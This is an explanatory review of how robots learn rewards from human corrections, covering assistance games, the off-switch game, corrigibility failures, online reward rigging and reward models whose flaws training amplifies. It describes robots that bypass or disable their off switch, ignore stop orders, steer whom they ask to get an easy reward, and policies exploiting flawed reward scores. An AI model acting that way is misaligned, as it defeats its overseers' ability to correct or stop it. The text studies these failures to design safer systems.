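The researchers compared this method with a network that learned the reward from full demonstrations, taking as input the known features and 27 raw numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects. In three tasks with one missing feature each, they measured the error of each learned reward against the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Feature traces gave smaller errors at every amount of data, although a demonstration contained about twice as many points as a trace. Adding traces also reduced the error, but adding demonstrations did not do so consistently.

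Twelve people who had not used the method before taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic prevented tests on the real one. Their features were noisier than an expert's. When the robot was missing one feature, the novices' features still led to better rewards than the network that learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But this advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole reward from novices' features. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether people without technical training could work out for themselves what to teach.

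### Learning without a feature list

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score states directly, without a list of features. For each demonstration or correction, a program makes slightly deformed copies of the person's motion, and training raises the original's score above those of the copies. The person's answers to preference questions train the same network. The robot trains three such networks separately and can ask the person about pairs of motions on which they disagree.

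The researchers compared their method with one that uses feature traces and one that uses only a fixed list of features. Simulated people taught a real arm to stay near a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the trace method also received ten traces for every missing feature.

| What the robot knew | Result of learning without a list |
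|---|---|
| All relevant features | Similar to both other methods for the table, worse than traces for the laptop, worse than both for the cup |
| All but one | Better than both for the laptop and cup; better than traces for the table, and similar to the fixed list |
| None | Better than both on all three tasks |

This result and the earlier one, in which feature traces beat learning from raw states, may both be right, though they seem to conflict. The studies used different methods for learning from raw states, and different tests. Mehta and Losey scored the path the robot finally took, whereas Bobu and colleagues checked the reward everywhere the arm could reach. A network can produce good paths for the task it was taught but inaccurate rewards elsewhere. A home robot needs good paths and rewards that are accurate elsewhere, because people will eventually move objects such as the laptop.

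A flexible network also makes it harder to notice that the robot's representation is missing something, because a network that can fit almost any push will seldom fit poorly. Disagreement between the three networks is another warning sign, but they may all learn the same wrong explanation if they are trained on the same few motions.

### Features from language models

A language model can often infer what a person cares about from very little evidence, because many people share the same preferences. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give a model a person's demonstration and the path that the robot would have taken. The model identifies the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. Ordinary inference then fits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path is close enough to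 the demonstration. When the missing feature was distance to a laptop and the arm had to reach new goals, the resulting paths scored 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 is the best. However, the simulation decided when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng, Li and colleagues suggest that a person could decide instead.

Their method, called ALGAE, only adds features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which can also broaden and remove them. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It then sets the features' weights from demonstrations.

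The researchers tested it in a small grid world, scoring paths on the same 0-to-1 scale. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and with asking the language model once for a whole new list.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs one removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
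| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removal only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A simulated robot arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects changed between them. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people also typed their own corrections, and rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding what they meant. But the researchers showed them the path to correct towards, so the study didn't test their own preferences.

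This matters because the approach relies on common sense and, as the researchers acknowledge, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. They used GPT-4o. A newer model would probably write better code, but it couldn't tell from general knowledge that somebody minds drips on this rug and not on the one in the hall. FLEX also doesn't infer weights from corrections, so it learns nothing from "stay even further away from the laptop" if distance from the laptop is already on its list of features.

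Words work well for a feature with an obvious name, but traces are better for conveying a shape. For example, one feature in the 2022 experiments kept the arm three times as far from a person's front as from their sides, which is easier to show than to describe.

### Short lists and raw images

A robot with a short list of features can learn from a few pushes because it has little to learn, but the list will always leave something out. A camera image includes the rug, the glass and the laptop, but also many things irrelevant to what the person wants.

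Suppose a person has labelled ten of a robot's motions good or bad, and the robot also has some irrelevant readings that each take one of two values at random. The chance that a given reading matches all ten labels is 1 in 1,024. With four irrelevant readings, the chance that at least one matches is 0.4%, and with 97 it is 9%. A 224 by 224 colour image contains about 150,000 values, so about 147 would match by chance. This is only a rough guide because neighbouring pixels aren't independent. A network can also combine pixels, which creates far more false patterns.

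Bobu and colleagues had this problem well before they worked with images. A full description of their arm and two objects took 97 numbers, and networks trained on it often learned accidental patterns. They cut the description to 36 numbers, but still had to train each feature on either positions or orientations because using both worked badly.

For the coffee arm, a short list that can grow is probably the best choice, since its owner will supply only a few corrections. Learning without a list makes more sense when the task is so new that nobody can name its features. Large pretrained models reduce the problem of false patterns because they can already recognize a rug, but their training covers only rugs in general.

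### When a missing feature can be learned

A robot can learn a feature only if its inputs differ when the feature differs. Sometimes a sensor captures the information but the learning program never receives it. Ngui and colleagues tested such a case, a preference for avoiding a laptop only when the cup is open. The original trace method receives objects' positions but not their properties, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups, and more traces would not have helped. Two networks that received those properties had almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers entered the properties by hand, but a camera could often detect whether a cup has a lid.

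In other cases no sensor has the information. Several features that might be missing from the coffee arm's list show the difference.

| Missing feature | Available readings | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mug is over the rug | Camera image that shows the rug | A program that finds the rug, then a sentence or a few traces |
| Mug has no lid | Camera image, if the rim is visible | Adding the lid to the network's inputs |
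| Coffee is hot enough to burn | None | A thermal camera, or treating all coffee as hot |
| Person feels crowded | Distance and posture, which are ambiguous | Asking the person |

A language model doesn't remove this limit, because no code can compute the temperature of coffee from joint angles.

The earlier check on staged recordings also works for a new feature if the engineer holds back a few traces and tests whether the network orders their points correctly. Bobu and colleagues suggest repeating the fit test with the new feature added to the list. If the original push still fits badly, the robot has learned the wrong feature or is missing another one.

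## Deciding when to act, ask or stop while the reward is uncertain

A robot arm's reward function may still lack a feature or have an uncertain weight when the arm is already holding a mug and a person is waiting for coffee. The robot can act on its current reward estimate, ask the person, or stop.

Suppose the robot can only reach the person by passing over a laptop. The trip is worth 10 points if the person doesn't mind (60% likely, by the robot's estimate) and −20 if they do (40%).

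| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the trip | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Stay put | | 0 |
| Propose the trip to a person who judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Propose it to a person who errs one time in five | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

Asking is valuable because the person can stop a bad trip and still allow a good one. If the person answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than staying put if e is below 43%.

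### When a question costs too much

Questions interrupt people. If we subtract c points for each question, asking in this example is no longer worthwhile once c reaches 6 with a perfect judge, or 3.2 with a judge who is wrong one time in five.

Whether the robot should ask also depends on how sure it already is. Let p be the probability that the person doesn't mind. Making the trip is worth 30p − 20, and asking the less reliable person is worth 12p − 4 − c. The robot should ask only when asking is worth more than making the trip and more than 0.

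| Person | Cost of a question | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 10% and 95% |
| Wrong one time in five | 1 | 42% and 83% |
| Wrong one time in five | 3 | 58% and 72% |
| Wrong one time in five | 4 or more | Never |

The robot should stay put below each range and make the trip above it. These figures cover a single trip. If the answer will also apply on later days, one question serves many trips, so the robot should ask more readily in its first week than the table shows.

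### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that covers acting, asking and teaching together. Later papers call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences, such as the weights on the features. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it from what the person does. Its goal is to earn reward for the person, which differs from copying the person's goals. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

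Asking and teaching can emerge without being written into the definition, because the players share a reward and one has information that the other lacks. In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are the best pair on their own, worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that treats the pair as an expert's choice would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 points but teaches the robot to make a batch worth 4.1 more.

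Somebody who swings a mug unusually wide of a laptop while guiding a robot's arm may be exaggerating to teach the robot. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot significantly better reward estimates than demonstrations that only maximized reward. Programs gave the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how well real people teach.

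Once the person can provide no more evidence, the robot does best by planning with the average of its remaining reward estimates. In the laptop example, the trip's average value is −2, so the robot stays put. Planning with the average goes wrong when the robot could still learn something, because the average is the same whether or not there is anyone to ask.

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, which makes the problem much smaller than a general game with hidden information. The reduced problem still has one hidden state for every combination of world state and θ, so 1,000 world states and 10,000 possible values of θ give 10 million hidden states. The proof also assumes that the person and the robot agreed on a joint strategy beforehand, which the paper calls infeasible in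 reality.

Most tests have been small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier ones used two-dimensional grids, about ten or fewer reward parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, whereas the coffee arm would have 10⁴ with four features and ten possible weights for each. *AssistanceZero* adapts methods that other researchers developed for large games.

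### The off switch

A person's last resort is to stop the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot that maximizes expected reward would let a person do so. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. A coffee arm, for example, could bypass the person by setting off before anyone can answer.

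Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If the person always judges correctly, then

Δ = min( P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0] )

In the laptop example, Δ is the smaller of 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 20, which is 6. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot were 99% sure that the person didn't mind, Δ would still be 0.2.

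The robot's incentive to wait comes from the link between the person's decision and U. If the switch worked at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Human mistakes weaken that link. At 99% confidence, making the trip is worth 9.7 points and proposing it to someone who errs 5% of the time is worth about 9.4, so the robot sets off without waiting. This can be the right decision, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

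If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive is

Δ = σ²·E[ π′(U) ] − |μ|·P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is the slope of π, which is high when people's decisions depend strongly on U. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If the person judges perfectly and μ = 5, Δ is about 2 points at σ = 10 but only 0.004 at σ = 2.

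An engineer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when many actions were available.

Later work adds conditions for a robot to allow shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The paper's example assumes that the robot and the person share the same prior, which it notes is unlikely in practice. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should, including that people never request a shutdown needlessly and that the robot knows what they have observed. The second is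 hard to meet in a kitchen, where someone may stop the arm because of a drip that its camera can't see.

### Confident and wrong

The off-switch result depends on the robot's belief being reasonable. Suppose the person minds drips on a rug, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes rugs. The robot believes a trip over the rug is worth 10 points with probability 60% and 4 points with probability 40%. The expected value of making the trip is then 7.6 points, while that of proposing it to someone who errs one time in five is 6.1. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and if the person says "stop", it treats this as a mistake.

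*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot compute 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and in half of those cases the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than all the good outcomes can make up for.

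A program that always obeys the shutdown order helps, because the person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores that order. This earns 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Just adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes a correctly programmed robot shut itself down too. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by stopping works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, because it will avoid the button for even a tiny gain.

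A related objection, known as fully updated deference, applies even without a bug. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates it with a machine told to maximize whatever is written in an envelope that it can't open. While the machine is guessing, people's objections are useful evidence. But it may be able to learn the same things by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing new from another objection and has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

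One reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs their corrections. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this conditional deference is a feature or a bug. Another reply is that evidence about people seldom settles the reward completely. Two rewards may both fit every choice somebody has made and still favor different actions in the next room, so the robot has a reason to keep asking. Both replies assume that the intended reward is among the robot's candidates and that its model of people is roughly right. Neither answers Carey's objection, which concerns cases where that assumption fails.

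Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and works even if the prior, the reward or the list of actions is wrong. This is fairly easy for a robot arm, because an emergency stop can cut power to the motors and the arm can't rewire the stop. It is much harder for a machine that can copy itself or change its own program.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward added up over time can meet a standard set of five requirements for accepting correction. It instead proposes separate safety rewards that rank above the task reward, so no number of delivered coffees could make up for ignoring a command to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires that a robot neither block its own shutdown nor cause it, which rules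 out Carey's robot that stops to collect a reward.

### Obedience and performance

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives. If a person gives the best order 80% of the time, an obedient robot does the best thing 80% of the time. A robot that knew the person's preferences exactly would do the best thing every time, but it would have to disobey one order in five.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. A robot with correct models does at least as well as an obedient one, and it is perfectly obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

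The advantage depends on the robot's list of features. When the list had extra, irrelevant features, the simulated robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still did better than a robot that followed every order. When features were missing, it obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than that robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot should have too many features rather than too few. But a robot needs a short list when people will give only a few corrections, so a robot with a short list ought to be more obedient to compensate.

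They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the weights that make that order most likely and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If they often would not have, its features can't explain the person's orders, and it should go on obeying. In simulation, this recovered much of what a robot with missing features would otherwise have lost.

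Carey gives a case that this test misses. Suppose the arm's software treats "set the mug down beside the laptop" and "set the mug down on the laptop" as one action, and always puts the mug on the laptop. It would predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the test, but still put the mug in the wrong place when told to set it beside the laptop.

Sometimes obeying is clearly wrong. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers robots that fetch things in a care home for elderly people. Someone may ask for a knife outside the kitchen or dining room, or a resident with a mental condition may ask for one at the table. The robot should then suggest another solution if it can. Orders to stop are different because a robot arm serving coffee usually only delays the drink if it stops wrongly, but can burn someone if it continues wrongly. It therefore makes sense to build the arm so that it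 always obeys "stop" and treats other orders as strong evidence of what people want.

### Steering the evidence

In the cases so far, the person's answer revealed a preference that existed before the robot asked. But some robots learn their reward while trying to maximize it. If such a robot's actions affect what it learns, it can score more by acting so that it learns a reward that is easy to earn.

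Suppose two people live in a house, and the robot arm can ask either of them whether it may carry coffee over the laptop. It adopts whatever answer it gets. If the answer is yes, the short route earns 10 points; if no, its best option is a slow detour worth 1 point. If the arm knows that the first resident always says yes and the second always says no, it will ask the first, even if the laptop belongs to the second.

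Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that rule out different kinds of steering. Let h be the complete record of what the robot did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that record. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

E[ Σ P(R | h)·R ]

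is the same for every policy the robot could follow from any point onwards. The process is uninfluenceable if the record only provides evidence about a reward that the environment had already settled:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment, including how each resident would answer, and the sum covers all of them.

| What the robot believes about the residents | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
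|---|---|---|
| The first always says yes, the second always says no | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to say yes or no, independently | Yes | No |
| They always agree, and yes and no are equally likely | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the robot can't make a yes more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the residents disagree, its choice determines which reward it gets, so it might as well ask whoever is nearer. In the third row, asking either resident reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse is true, in terms of expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

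Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a similar problem, in which a child asks its mother or father whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. The agents lost 0.1 points with each move, and the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared ordinary agents with agents whose learning process was uninfluenceable.

| Situation | What the ordinary agent did | Its score under the correct reward | Score of the uninfluenceable agent |
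|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor | Walked to the mother to get an answer it already knew | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| It knows that both will say doctor | Asked nobody and took the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent and unknown | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second case is the most worrying for a household robot. As long as the agent didn't ask, its learned reward stayed at the average of the two, which made the money worth about 5 points. Asking would have replaced this with a reward worth 1. A coffee arm built this way would avoid asking about the laptop exactly when it expected the answer to be no.

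A riggable agent may accept a loss under every reward it is considering. If asking the mother lost the agent an extra point whichever career was right, it would still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

An assistance game avoids this because the person's preferences θ are fixed before the robot acts. A robot that expects the person to say no already gives the laptop crossing a low value, so it gains nothing by not asking. This protection depends on how the robot models people. If it treats every yes as sincere, it may learn the wrong reward from someone on a video call who waves it through without looking.

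Armstrong and colleagues also describe how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, the robot could maximize the reward that the laptop's owner would have stated if it had gone straight to them and asked. It would then gain nothing by asking someone else. But somebody has to define "owner" and "asked" precisely enough for a program, and the robot has to predict an answer it may never hear. They add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so some of the flexibility that makes online learning attractive also makes rigging possible.

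A simpler precaution for a coffee arm is to have a separate fixed program decide whom to ask and when. The arm's motions could still affect the answers, but the policy could no longer choose a convenient person or moment.

### When the corrections end

After people stop correcting a robot, it must still decide how to act given its remaining uncertainty. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, study this with a robot arm carrying coffee, a laptop, and a table region that the person may or may not want the arm to cross. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, it also moves away from the nearby table, so an ordinary learner learns to avoid both.

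Their method uses a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, to estimate each weight and how uncertain that estimate is. After the push, the robot's estimate has low uncertainty for the laptop's weight and high uncertainty for the table's. While the person is still available, the robot chooses starting positions or virtual scenes where its path will interact with the table, so that the next correction is informative about the table's weight.

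After the corrections end, the robot starts avoiding what it is unsure about. It considers its best estimate of the feature weights and, for each of the k features, two alternatives one standard deviation away, for a total of 2k + 1 weightings. It finds the best possible score under each weighting and plans with the weighting whose best score is lowest.

A milder form of worst-case planning considers only weights within one standard deviation of the estimate and plans with the lowest. Suppose the estimated weight for crossing the table is +0.2, so crossing is slightly better than going around. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the lowest weight is −0.3 and the arm goes around. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the lowest weight is +0.1 and the arm crosses.

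In simulations with 48 scenes, the robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than one that didn't, even though the simulated person's corrections were biased. Losey and O'Malley show the cautious planning only through example paths, and they didn't test it with people. The method also covers only features already on the robot's list.

### The case for a fixed reward

A manufacturer may reasonably prefer to write one reward, test it thoroughly, train a policy on it and then change neither. The robot arm's behaviour is then more predictable, because its policy stays the same after inspection. When something goes wrong, an engineer can read the reward and work out which term was responsible, without reconstructing months of a customer's pushes and answers. Certification is also simpler, because the tests apply to every arm sold with that policy, whereas arms that learn at home will gradually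 diverge.

A fixed reward also avoids several of the problems above, because it needs no prior over rewards or model of people's mistakes, and the robot cannot influence it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize a reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot influence that reward, though it could influence one that somebody will write an hour from now. A robot that is certain of its reward may have an incentive to bypass its off switch, but a simple arm with a hardware stop has no way to do so.

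The main argument against fixed rewards is that they are incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an extreme version of this argument. It analyses an agent whose designers specify a proxy reward once, based only on outcomes, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. A result is a catastrophe if its true value falls below a threshold, which is at most the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world. For example, an untrained humanoid robot following such a policy would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.

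They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least this much information about the true reward:

I ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold is above what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward leads to about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference query yields at most one bit, so that would take more than two million answers.

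We can conclude little about a coffee arm from this bound, because the proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that a wet laptop is bad gives the arm no information about a wet phone. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a similar bound for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but they still assume that the groups are independent of each other. A real arm also knows its surroundings imperfectly and can change them in only a few ways.

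Another theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports fixed rewards for limited machines. Some proxy does better than the uninformed baseline, however little information the designers provide, if the agent stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. The only other requirement is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify that proxy or how close the agent must stay. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that keeps learning people's preferences could do better than one with a fixed reward, but their theory doesn't cover this case.

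A reasonable compromise for the coffee arm is to update its reward only between releases. The arm records pushes, stops and answers during the week without changing its reward. Engineers or an automatic process then update the reward, repeat the tests, and release a new version. Between releases, the arm asks before passing over anything the tests didn't include, and a hardware switch can stop it at any time. The drawback is that somebody who pushes the mug away from a rug on Monday may have to do it again on Tuesday.

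## Testing a reward before and after training on it

Before an engineer trains the coffee arm on a new reward, it's worth finding out what the arm will do more often as a result. Engineers usually check before training that the reward is higher for successes than for failures, and during training that the robot succeeds more often.

Measuring task success catches many bad rewards. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

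*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that passes both checks. The robot succeeds more often but also performs the right action on the wrong object more often.

### The wrong drawer

In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers took these distances from the simulator, while the reward models saw only images, so a mistake in the reward couldn't affect the measurement.

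The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it on several learned rewards and, as a control, on a reward based on the true opening of the middle drawer.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
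| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward (larger version) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, by 9 to 14 points. Only the reward differed between these runs and the control, so the reward caused the increase. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

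The wrong-object rate can miss episodes in which the arm opens both drawers, because those can still count as successes. The share of all episodes in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the true reward.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row below.

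| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

### Why the accuracy figure looks good

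The AUROC is a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 on the starting policy's episodes, but 0.54 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the arm mostly made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so the average is

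0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its figure for those failures would have been 0 instead of 0.539, but its overall figure would still have been 0.76. The overall figure can therefore stay high despite a serious error if most failures in the test set are easy.

The researchers also rescored recorded episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score evidently depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names, and RoboReward had the same fault.

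### What training makes more common

A simple formula predicts much of this. Many training methods limit how far a policy moves from where it started. In the idealized version, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(τ) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here τ is an episode, r(τ) is its score, π₀ is the starting policy, and KL measures how much the two policies' episodes differ. A small β permits large changes.

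To find the best policy, let M be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's episodes, and define

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / M

Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log M − β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Adding up the episodes in one outcome class c gives

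new share of c = old share of c × M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) within that class.

The drawer task started with about 17% successes (mean score 0.64), 14% wrong-object failures (0.61) and 69% other failures (about 0.18). At β = 0.3, exp(r/β) is about 8.4 for a success, 7.6 for a wrong-object failure and 1.8 for another failure. Multiplying each share by its factor and rescaling gives the third row below.

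| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because both wrong-object failures and successes replace other kinds of failure. The table uses each class's mean score instead of averaging exp(r/β) over its episodes, which understates the weight of classes whose scores vary widely.

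Luo and colleagues did the calculation with individual episodes, choosing β so that the average score rose by as much as it had in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Some difference is unsurprising, because the formula only reweights behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

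When β is large, training is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of all episodes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak training, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. They also show that stronger training can reverse this result, because exp(r/β) then gives most of the weight to a few very high scores. A harmful behaviour with a low average score can therefore still spread if a few of its episodes score extremely well.

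#### Outcomes that compete directly

Sometimes training can make an outcome more common only by replacing certain others. In a second task, an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so training it to prefer one position turned correct stacks into wrong ones, or the reverse. The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks.

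Robometer gave a stack a higher score when the arm had picked up the cube from one particular position, whichever cube was there. When a nearly red decoy sat in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Before training on Robometer's scores, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and the share of episodes with wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the true reward instead eliminated wrong stacks.

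The team correctly predicted that wrong stacks would not increase in two other arrangements. In one, they swapped the two cubes. In the other, they left the target in its original position but trained with both the nearly red decoy and a blue one. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both arrangements. A reward that works with the coffee mug to the left of another mug may therefore fail when somebody swaps the mugs.

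### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's episodes, so an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they can replace.

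In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other episode, so the check compared their mean reward with the mean over all episodes. Each check used 120 to 512 episodes, while one training run used 5,040. The prediction was right in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. On videos of the real Franka arm's starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean reward of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

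Someone has to decide which failures to label, and the failures also have to occur. If the arm wets a laptop in 1% of episodes, there is about a 30% chance that it won't wet one in 120 episodes. Engineers can stage such a failure and score the recording, but a staged spill may look different from one that training produces.

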